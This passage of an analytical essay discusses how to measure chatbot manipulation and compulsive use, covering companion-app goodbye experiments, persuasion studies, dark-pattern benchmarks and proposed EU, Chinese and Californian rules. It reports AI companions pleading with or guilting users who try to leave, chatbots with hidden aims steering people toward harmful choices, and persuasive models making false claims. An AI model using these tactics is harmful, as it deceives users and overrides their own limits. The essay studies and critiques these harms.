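An effect of one in 23 is only about 4 percentage points, so roughly a fifth of the people with cold versions must have fitted the pattern too. People are unlikely to become dependent on a formal chatbot that discusses government policy, so some of this group may simply have liked the study. Sadness rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose both daily access to the chatbot and their paid sessions.

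Sadness is also an odd measure of wanting. Someone can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another, and a smoker can want a cigarette without being sad that the last one is finished. Kirk and colleagues also asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, which seems closer to wanting, but they combined the answers with those to a question about using its advice. Warm versions of the AI raised this combined score too, but only by about 3 points.

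The trial measured liking, attachment and mood, but not whether people kept their own limits. The researchers decided when each conversation took place and roughly how long it lasted, so nobody could stay much longer than planned. The results still give companies a reason to be careful with short tests. If people prefer a warm chatbot on the first day but have partly lost interest by the end of the month, companies that choose designs by first impressions will make chatbots warmer than people would choose after using them for longer.

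### Saying goodbye to a companion

The experiments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* are more relevant because they are about leaving a conversation. The researchers first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Across three sets of conversations, 12% to 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. Most people apparently just close the app, so replies to a goodbye can account for only some of the time that people spend against their intentions.

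The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 27% of Character.ai's and 14% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. These differences suggest that companies can avoid such messages.

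To test the messages' effects, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 other people read one of the replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

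| Type of reply | Example | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
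| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain one. The most effective was the promise of one more thing, which worked by making people curious. People also minded it least, so a company that watches only for complaints might keep it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

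Neither expected enjoyment nor guilt explained why people delayed leaving. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months than to someone who met it 15 minutes ago. With several of the replies, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, probably because they sent a quick retort and left.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to one of the manipulative messages. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. These people seem to have been trying to go, but it often takes another message or two to end a conversation politely, so their replies are weak evidence that they had lost control.

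The experiment measured time, messages and feelings after a goodbye, but not whether people kept their own limits. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, gave them three farewells to choose from, and told them they could stay as long as they wanted. Someone with nothing else to do who stayed to hear one more thing may not have gone against any intention. Participants also said goodbye only once, whereas impaired control means repeatedly failing to keep one's own limits.

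### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, assigned at random. The participants all used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

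The people who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16. They also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would usually get from AI. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that even practical use of AI can replace some contact with other people, but it doesn't show impaired control. A man who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning his sister may become lonelier without exceeding any limit he set on his use.

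Of the 263 people who finished the two-week version, 49 used AI at some point when they had agreed not to. These cases do not necessarily show impaired control, because the researchers had set the limit and offered $80 for keeping it. Someone who needed ChatGPT for an urgent job could sensibly have given up the money. The sample probably left out people who would have found it hardest to stop, because Zhao and colleagues accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

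Two weeks later, problematic use had fallen in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. The group that had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the other group did. But among the participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or time spent. The records may have missed a real difference, since only about half of the participants shared them. Or two weeks without AI may have changed how people saw their habits more than it changed the habits. If so, a study of broken limits that relied only on self-reports could also mistake a change in perception for a change in behavior.

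The longer break left people feeling more autonomous at the follow-up, though not at the end of the break. The question was about their lives in general, so the result doesn't show that they had more control over their use of AI. To find out, researchers could ask people how much they want to use AI after the break, then compare their answers with their usage records.

### Which result comes closest

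The goodbye experiment comes closest to meeting the impaired-control test. It assigned replies at random, so the replies must have caused the difference in how long people stayed. It also compared manipulative messages with a plain one. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues instead varied a chatbot's general manner, and Zhao and colleagues removed the chatbot altogether. However, the goodbye experiment did not include people who wanted to leave for their own reasons and repeatedly failed to do so.

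The Reddit accounts include such people but can't show what caused their failures. Combining these accounts with the evidence on replies to goodbyes would not fill that gap, because staying 80 seconds longer after a single goodbye is very different from losing every evening to an app. Many of the Reddit users also seem to have had trouble staying away from the chatbot in the first place, which a reply to a goodbye can't explain because it comes only after the person has started chatting.

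The goodbye studies also provide some of what the evidence reading needs, including independent ratings of manipulation. People who saw only the messages, and didn't know how long anyone had stayed, rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than a plain one. The same five replies kept people longer, so delay and manipulation have gone together so far.

But the comparison included only one innocent message, which gave people no reason to stay. A fairer comparison would include honest messages that give people a reason, such as a reminder that the user hasn't saved a letter they were writing. If those messages keep people just as long, staying after a goodbye is poor evidence of manipulation.

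## Whether the test applies to persuasion

A voter who opposes a new airport runway asks a chatbot about it, reads its case for the runway, changes her mind and signs a petition in favour. She had never resolved to keep opposing the runway, and she now wants to sign. The chatbot's influence therefore does not count as manipulative under the impaired-control test, even if every figure it gave her was false.

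Impaired control is a gap between what people intend and what they do. Much persuasion changes what people intend, so if it succeeds completely, it leaves no gap. The man with the companion app returns to his twenty-minute limit in the morning, whereas the voter may still favour the runway.

### What experiments on persuasion measure

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about either money or emotional problems. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics.

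In the financial dilemmas, people shifted to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the hidden-aim assistant and 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives a smaller gap, 62% against 36%.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the tactics did not increase harmful shifts. Most participants found even the manipulative assistants helpful.

The experiment shows that a hidden aim can steer people's choices, at least when nothing real is at stake. But the participants had no limit to break, and the researchers decided which options were harmful.

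Political persuasion is harder to judge because there is often no agreed right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A model told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than a point.

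The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims. This loss of accuracy matters a great deal on accounts that tie manipulation to deception, but measuring broken limits would not detect it.

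AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues later found, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting people to act on views they already hold is nearly the opposite of impairing their control, so a large effect on behaviour does not by itself suggest a loss of control.

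### Scoring the system or its effects on people

Another approach is to score what the system writes, without studying its users. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and used other models to check the responses for six kinds of dark pattern. On average, they found the pattern being tested in 48% of responses. The rate was 79% for "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it), 77% for "user retention" (trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user), and 13% for sycophancy, such as reinforcing a user's existing views.

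Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to provoke these patterns, so 48% is not the rate in ordinary use. Companies have also since replaced the models tested. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, need not involve influencing the user. The benchmark also can't show that a friendly response made anyone stay longer or change their mind. But a company can run it before releasing a model, without exposing anyone to manipulation.

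*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured both the system and its effects. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered public policies, investments or health supplements. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards.

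In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses, and the other model did so in 8.8%. But the two did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition. For investments and supplements, the model told to manipulate did better on some measures.

Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to produce less change. Those appeals may have backfired, or the model may have turned to them when people were already resisting. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found that manipulative strategies did not correlate with the size of belief change across 1,035 conversations.

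The number of tactics used is therefore a poor guide to their effect. Ineffective tactics still aren't harmless, since a failed guilt trip is an attempt to manipulate someone. Also, both models in the DeepMind comparison hid their goal, so it didn't compare manipulation with honesty.

The impaired-control test is one of several that measure effects on people. Such measures can confuse manipulation with good argument, since both change people's minds, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". For time spent on an app, the limit a user set helps show which changes were unwelcome. Persuasion usually has no such standard, so anyone extending the test to it has to find one.

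### Asking again after disclosure

One possible standard is whether people still endorse a change after learning how it came about. Like the clinical construct it borrows from, this standard judges an episode by the person's own view outside it, as when researchers ask a user the next morning whether he stands by having stayed late.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tried something similar with 2,012 American e-book readers. Participants chose a book using a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those using the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books.

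Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. They chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices.

That conclusion seems too strong. Only 30% to 39% of participants in each group had kept their book, so a fall of 5 points amounts to about one in seven of them. In addition, the only alternative to the book was a dollar. Someone who would have preferred a different book if the chatbot had described it fairly might still prefer the sponsored one to a dollar. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would have been a better test of endorsement.

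Beliefs can change much more after a disclosure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), a chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about and raised their belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. When a chatbot had argued against a conspiracy theory, corrections did not reduce its effect.

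Misleading persuasion collapsed and better-founded persuasion survived, as one would hope. But the second conversation supplied counterarguments as well as disclosure, so people may have changed their minds because of the new evidence, not because they objected to how the chatbot had influenced them.

The form of the disclosure matters too. In the book experiment, an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that identifies and explains a chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Among 488 people seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, those who had the interface shifted 78% less towards that aim.

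The explanations may have helped people see what the chatbot was doing, or made them distrust anything it said. All the participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether similar warnings would also put people off honest advice. To test endorsement fairly, researchers should describe honest and manipulative conversations in equally neutral words.

Even a fair version of the test would make mistakes. If a chatbot has convinced a man that his doctors are lying, he may dismiss the disclosure as another lie, and the test will then count him as endorsing his new belief. A woman who quit smoking after a chatbot showed her accurate pictures of diseased lungs may be annoyed to learn that the company had tested which picture worked best. If she says she no longer endorses the change, the test will count an honest and useful message as manipulation.

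### Waiting before asking again

A cooling-off period uses the same comparison between a judgment made under pressure and a calmer one. If people return to their earlier view after a week, the persuader may have only overwhelmed them temporarily.

Honest persuasion also wears off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If fading were a sign of manipulation, the humans would look at least as manipulative as the AI. More likely, participants forgot much of what they had been told.

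The length of the wait also affects the result. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The same kind of influence could therefore pass the test after one month and fail it after eight.

Researchers could separate forgetting from rejection by letting people reread the conversation before asking them again. Rereading should convince people again if they had forgotten a good argument, but not if they had recognized a bad one. Rereading might also mislead people a second time, so some participants should get a neutral summary of the same claims.

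A further problem is that people's later choices about money may not show whether they regret earlier ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. That doesn't mean the donors regretted their first gift, since they may have been glad to give once and felt no need to do it again. A charity could measure regret more directly by holding each donation for a week and letting donors take it back.

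A cooling-off test would wrongly pass any lie that nobody corrects. A saver who was falsely told that the government guarantees his fund may believe it just as firmly a year later. Cooling off also comes too late for choices that people can't undo, such as a vote.

### Refusing as planned

The extension closest to the clinical construct would test whether people can decline after resolving to do so. Before a conversation, participants would state a resolution, such as keeping their whole bonus. Researchers would then randomly assign them to a persuasive or neutral chatbot and count how many in each group kept their resolution.

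The donation experiment came fairly close to this, because the researchers asked people beforehand how willing they were to donate. But someone can be reluctant to donate without having resolved not to. A woman who expects to keep her pound may not mind if someone gives her a good reason to donate it.

This extension would wrongly pass persuasion aimed at people who have made no resolution, including the voter and the saver. It would also wrongly fail some good advice. Suppose a man with chest pain has resolved not to bother a doctor, and a chatbot talks him into going. He has broken his resolution, but the chatbot may have saved his life. Asking him later whether he still endorses the resolution would usually catch this mistake.

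Most persuasion experiments also involve only one conversation on a topic, so adding a resolution to them would show whether people give in once, but not whether they repeatedly fail to refuse.

### A sales agent and a budget

Repeated persuasion is different because the original test can apply to it without extension. Suppose a clothes shop uses an AI sales agent to message customers. One customer tells an independent researcher that she wants to spend no more than £60 a month there. She has usually spent the £60 by the end of the first week, so anything she buys later in the month breaks her budget.

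The agent makes her four more offers each month. Suppose she has a 90% chance of refusing any one request, regardless of how many came before. Her chance of refusing all four is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Now suppose the agent answers each refusal with three further requests. She might face 16 in a month, and her chance of refusing them all is:

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

She would break her budget about one month in three with the first agent, and about four months in five with the second. Because no single message is hard to resist, an evaluation that scored each one separately might find little wrong with the persistent agent.

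So far the agent has only given her more chances to say yes. It wears her down if her resistance also weakens, so that she is more likely to accept the fourth request than the first. The shop's records could help show this. Customers who have refused three times are, on average, the more determined ones, so the share who accept should normally fall with each request. If it rises, and the later requests don't offer a lower price, the agent is probably wearing people down.

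To measure how persistence affects control, the shop could randomly assign customers to an agent that accepts the first refusal or to one that persists. Researchers would count the customers who exceed their original budget in at least three months out of six, excluding purchases the customers had good reason to make, such as a coat to replace a stolen one. A higher count with the persistent agent would show that its persistence impairs control, though this would not count as manipulation under accounts that require hidden influence.

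Such an experiment looks feasible, since *Selling in the Wild* (2026) already presents randomized field evidence on an AI sales agent. It would need to run for months, partly because people's relationship with a chatbot changes over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions, rated it as more competent and told it more about themselves. The study doesn't show that closeness makes people easier to persuade, but a sales agent that has talked with a customer for six months may have more influence than a single-session experiment would show.

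The agent could still get around the test by influencing what the customer buys but not how much she spends. In the book experiment, everyone chose one book, and the chatbot changed which one. A customer could likewise keep to her £60 budget every month and spend all of it on whatever the shop most wanted to sell.

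## Compulsive use as a legal standard

Lawmakers have begun to use ideas close to impaired control. The EU bans AI that manipulates people by impairing their ability to decide, and two EU proposals from autumn 2026 address features that encourage compulsive use. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes these proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But the proposals' main tests do not depend on whether people keep limits they set for themselves, so a count of broken limits could only serve as evidence of what those tests do measure.

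### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. An authority that wants to enforce it has to establish four things:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
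3. This causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

If an authority applied this to the companion app's goodbye messages, the invented experiment would help with the third point because it shows that the messages changed what some people did. The second point is harder to establish because the Act covers an impaired ability to make an informed decision, whereas impaired control is a failure to carry one out. The man with the app still knows what he decided at ten o'clock. But if Holton is right that temptation changes people's judgment, the messages may impair the decision he makes at half past ten. A record of him dropping his limits at night and restoring them in the morning would be some evidence of this.

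Many cases would fail on the fourth point, significant harm. Staying twenty minutes too long doesn't meet it, though months of lost sleep might. The authority would have to measure that harm separately.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, objects that there is no legal definition of "manipulation". (It also says the ban covers only high-risk sectors such as healthcare, but Article 5 has no such restriction.) The Act also sets no numerical threshold for "appreciable" impairment or "significant" harm. The choice of definition matters because, under the broadest one Krook considered, anyone who changed their plans after talking to a chatbot might count as manipulated.

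The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret material distortion in line with EU consumer law. They accept that a system can manipulate people without its provider intending it, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques in training. A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age, and one of the guidelines' examples is a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable rewards, encouraging compulsive use. But the guidelines offer no method for measuring compulsive use.

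### The preliminary finding against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), also in force, makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. Its articles do not mention addictive design. But recital 83, an introductory passage that helps regulators interpret the articles, refers to "online interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions", as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points out.

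In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission thinks TikTok did not adequately assess and reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations. In its announcement, the Commission said that such features may reduce users' self-control and that TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

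Both indicators are easy to obtain from logs, and they roughly match the distinction between starting and continuing. Opening the app very often may be a sign of trouble staying away, and long use at night may be a sign of trouble leaving. But neither measures what the user intended, so a teenager who happily messages her friends until one in the morning looks the same as one who had decided to be asleep by eleven. TikTok could tell them apart by asking a sample of users beforehand when they want to stop.

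The indicators are more defensible because the Commission only has to show that TikTok did not properly assess and reduce a risk, not that it made anyone lose control. Weak signs are enough reason to investigate, and TikTok is best placed to do so because it can switch off autoplay for a random group of users and see whether they stay within their limits more often.

### The KIDS Act and social media

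The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its Article 9 is about social media and video-sharing platforms. As Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, summarizes it, companies must not encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors through the way they design or run these platforms, whether they intend that effect or it is only likely. The article identifies several such designs:

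- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- features that pressure users to return regularly or lose benefits

Article 9 therefore defines addictive design partly by its purpose or likely effect and partly by example. It also turns guidance into a legal duty. The DSA already requires platforms to keep minors safe, but Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls that provision very vague and notes that the guidelines explaining it are not binding.

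Impaired control differs from both "compulsive" and "excessive" use. A girl who allows herself ten minutes on school nights but always takes thirty has impaired control, even though half an hour is hardly excessive and she may not feel compelled to continue.

The proposal would also cap social media use at an hour a day for 13- and 14-year-olds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. A boy who borrows his sister's phone to get around the cap has broken the EU's limit, not his own, just as drinkers in the bar study broke a limit set by researchers, so violations of the cap would be poor evidence of impaired control. The cap could still protect children who never think to set their own limit, whom the impaired-control test tends to miss.

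### The KIDS Act and chatbots

Article 14 sets a different standard for AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (quoted in Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, though the smallest companies would be exempt from monitoring.

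Because emotional dependence and impaired control can occur separately, Article 14 may not protect a child who keeps trying and failing to stop asking a chatbot about football but has no emotional attachment to the chatbot. Article 9 doesn't seem to help either, because its ban on encouraging compulsive use applies to social media and video platforms.

Roeingh mainly worries that no single message has to look harmful. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, tell the child that it missed them, and promise always to be there. Over months the child may come to rely on it, but the provider has to predict this before release. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Harmful dependency is also hard to distinguish from the attachment that makes a companion comforting.

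One part of Article 14 avoids this difficulty by regulating a feature. It would bar companions and chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. An inspector could check compliance without interviewing any children. The exception matters because, as Roeingh notes, a chatbot that cannot use a child's mention of suicide from the night before may miss a warning.

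*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey in which 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it. This suggests that Article 14 could matter to many children, although those who confide in a chatbot do not necessarily depend on it.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and protect adults too. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

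The proposal treats manipulation and addictive design separately. Article 10(1) bans interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. A blacklist adds ten practices that would always be illegal. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions.

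Article 17 covers addictive features, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or that companies could reasonably foresee having that effect. Companies could keep these features as long as users can switch them off.

If impaired control is treated as evidence of manipulation, Articles 10 and 17 are harder to keep apart. A feature that makes many people break their limits is more likely to be manipulative, so evidence gathered under Article 17 could also matter under Article 10. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, asks whether some addictive features might be unlawful as manipulation even if users can turn them off. The proposal needs to settle this, or companies will use the off switch as a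 defence.

An AI companion's reply to a user's goodbye would be a good test case. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so the law can apply even if the user buys nothing. Someone who says goodbye has decided to leave, and a companion that pleads with him three times is arguably trying to reverse that decision. If a court agreed, the pleading would be illegal without proof that he stayed. A single promise of "one more thing" might fall outside the blacklist because it isn't repeated, though it kept people longest in the goodbye experiment.

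**Vulnerable users.** Under the proposal, one ground for treating people as vulnerable is a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". This might cover a severely lonely user of a companion app, but someone would have to show that his loneliness was grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, and that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. If so, a company should test its messages on lonely users as a group, as in the invented experiment where nearly all the harm fell on the loneliest tenth.

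**The off switch.** The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximizing features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the switches to become another version of cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in, but that figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't show what the public wants. Allcott and colleagues do observe, however, that people rarely use the limit-setting tools on their phones, which is a good reason to expect that few would find the switch.

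When a change to the switch takes effect also matters. Someone who turns off autoplay in the morning may turn it back on that night. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, changes to a limit took effect the next day, and a switch with the same delay would be harder to undo on impulse.

### Rules in China and California

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The rules would bar providers from making addiction or dependence a design goal, and would require them to assess how dependent their users are and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also bar companion services from obstructing users who want to leave, a prohibition that describes the problem with the goodbye messages more directly than the EU proposals do.

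Measuring each user's dependence is more intrusive than using the same measure to compare two versions of a product. The provider would have to monitor people's emotional lives, and it would wrongly flag many users if dependence were rare. Sampling users with their consent would be enough to judge the product's design.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbots to suggest a break at least every three hours to users the operator knows are minors. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts as part of their annual reports to the state. This is a useful precedent because legislators could similarly require operators to use a sound measure of failed control.

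### Who has to prove what

The EU provisions differ in what someone has to show before a company is in breach:

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | A manipulative technique, impaired decisions, and actual or likely significant harm |
| DSA, Article 34 | In force; TikTok finding preliminary | The platform did not properly assess a systemic risk |
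| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Proposed | The design is intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Simulated relationships are likely to create emotional dependencies |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | The interface is likely to deceive, manipulate or distort behaviour, or is on the blacklist |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | The feature foreseeably encourages compulsive use and users cannot switch it off |

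A regulator can use a company's records to prove what effect the company intended, without studying any users. An email that proposes a goodbye message "for people who are trying to leave" would be strong evidence. But a company that tests forty messages and keeps the one that most increases the time users spend may never write such an email, so most of these provisions do not depend on intention alone.

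A regulator who only has to show a likely effect can act before many people are harmed, and can use studies of similar products. But "likely to encourage compulsive use" has no obvious threshold. A feature that raises the share of users who break their limits from 28% to 29% encourages compulsive use slightly, and a useful feature such as good search might do the same.

Measuring a product's effects in an experiment gives a more exact answer, but usually only after the company has built the product. The burden of proof also becomes very important, because an experiment can be inconclusive. In the invented goodbye experiment, 100 users per version were too few to show whether the messages did harm. If the regulator has to prove harm, the company benefits from this result. If the company has to prove that its product is safe, it needs better evidence and so has a reason to run a bigger study.

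The KIDS Act leans towards the second arrangement. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that technology companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. This seems reasonable for chatbots, because the company has the users and the logs and can vary the product. But companies shouldn't have to prove that no user ever loses control, because no company could do that.

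Lists of features avoid most of these problems. An inspector can quickly see whether an app has autoplay, and a company knows in advance what it may not do. But a list can't cover a design nobody has thought of yet, and it treats autoplay between the movements of a symphony the same as autoplay in a feed that keeps a child up until two in the morning. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update its blacklist of digital practices without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

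Lists and outcome tests could also work together. Regulators could presume that a listed feature encourages compulsive use. To rebut this, the company would need an experiment, checked by an independent researcher, showing that users keep to their limits as well with the feature as without it. For features not on the list, the regulator would have to produce the evidence.

### Clinical measures as evidence

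Failed control would be the most useful clinical measure for these laws. If users randomly assigned to one version of a product showed more failed control than users assigned to another, that would support a claim that a feature encourages compulsive use. A difference in total scores on an addiction questionnaire would be much weaker evidence.

The measure could also help to value lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission's impact assessment estimates the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. An hour on an app is a loss only if the user would rather have spent it on something else. To estimate that loss, the time users spend past a limit is a better measure than total screen time, provided they still endorse the limit the next day.

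The main difficulty for the KIDS Act is that its rules protect minors, while the best chatbot experiments, including the one on goodbye messages, tested adults. Researchers could learn little about how thirteen-year-olds were doing from the social media scale that Maurage and colleagues examined in 40 countries. They would first have to check whether children understand questions about limits, and whether the limits are their own or their parents'. Researchers would also struggle to justify giving children a feature they suspect is harmful. Removing a feature from a random group who already have it, as the Danish authority did with instant access to social media, is easier to defend.

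### Objections from both sides

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction. It adds that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

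The first point is right about the diagnosis, and lawmakers invited it by choosing the word "addictive". But a law can restrict a feature that makes people lose sleep against their will even if no one has a disorder. The point about books is stronger, because a rule against "excessive" use could easily cover a thriller that keeps a reader up past her bedtime. Measuring whether a feature works mainly by making people break limits they still endorse would help regulators distinguish designs that depend on this from the thriller.

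Other opponents, including Apple, Google and TikTok, argued in the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that existing EU rules already address these harms, according to European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Some critics of the companies agree about the law. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the current directive on unfair practices, properly interpreted, already prohibits interfaces that use big data and behavioural traits to make people spend more time on a service. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers deceptive design but replies that this has not stopped it from spreading, partly because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex assessments. Requiring a month-long experiment in every case would make unfairness even harder to prove, so it makes sense to keep experiments for disputed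 features and ban the obvious tricks outright.

The DSA Observatory (2026) argued in a policy brief that rules about individual decisions cannot deal with addictive design, because it wears users down and steers their behaviour and goals over time. This favours a measure that follows people for months over one that examines a single click. It is also a problem for the impaired-control test, because if an app gradually changes people's goals, they may set looser limits and break fewer of them.
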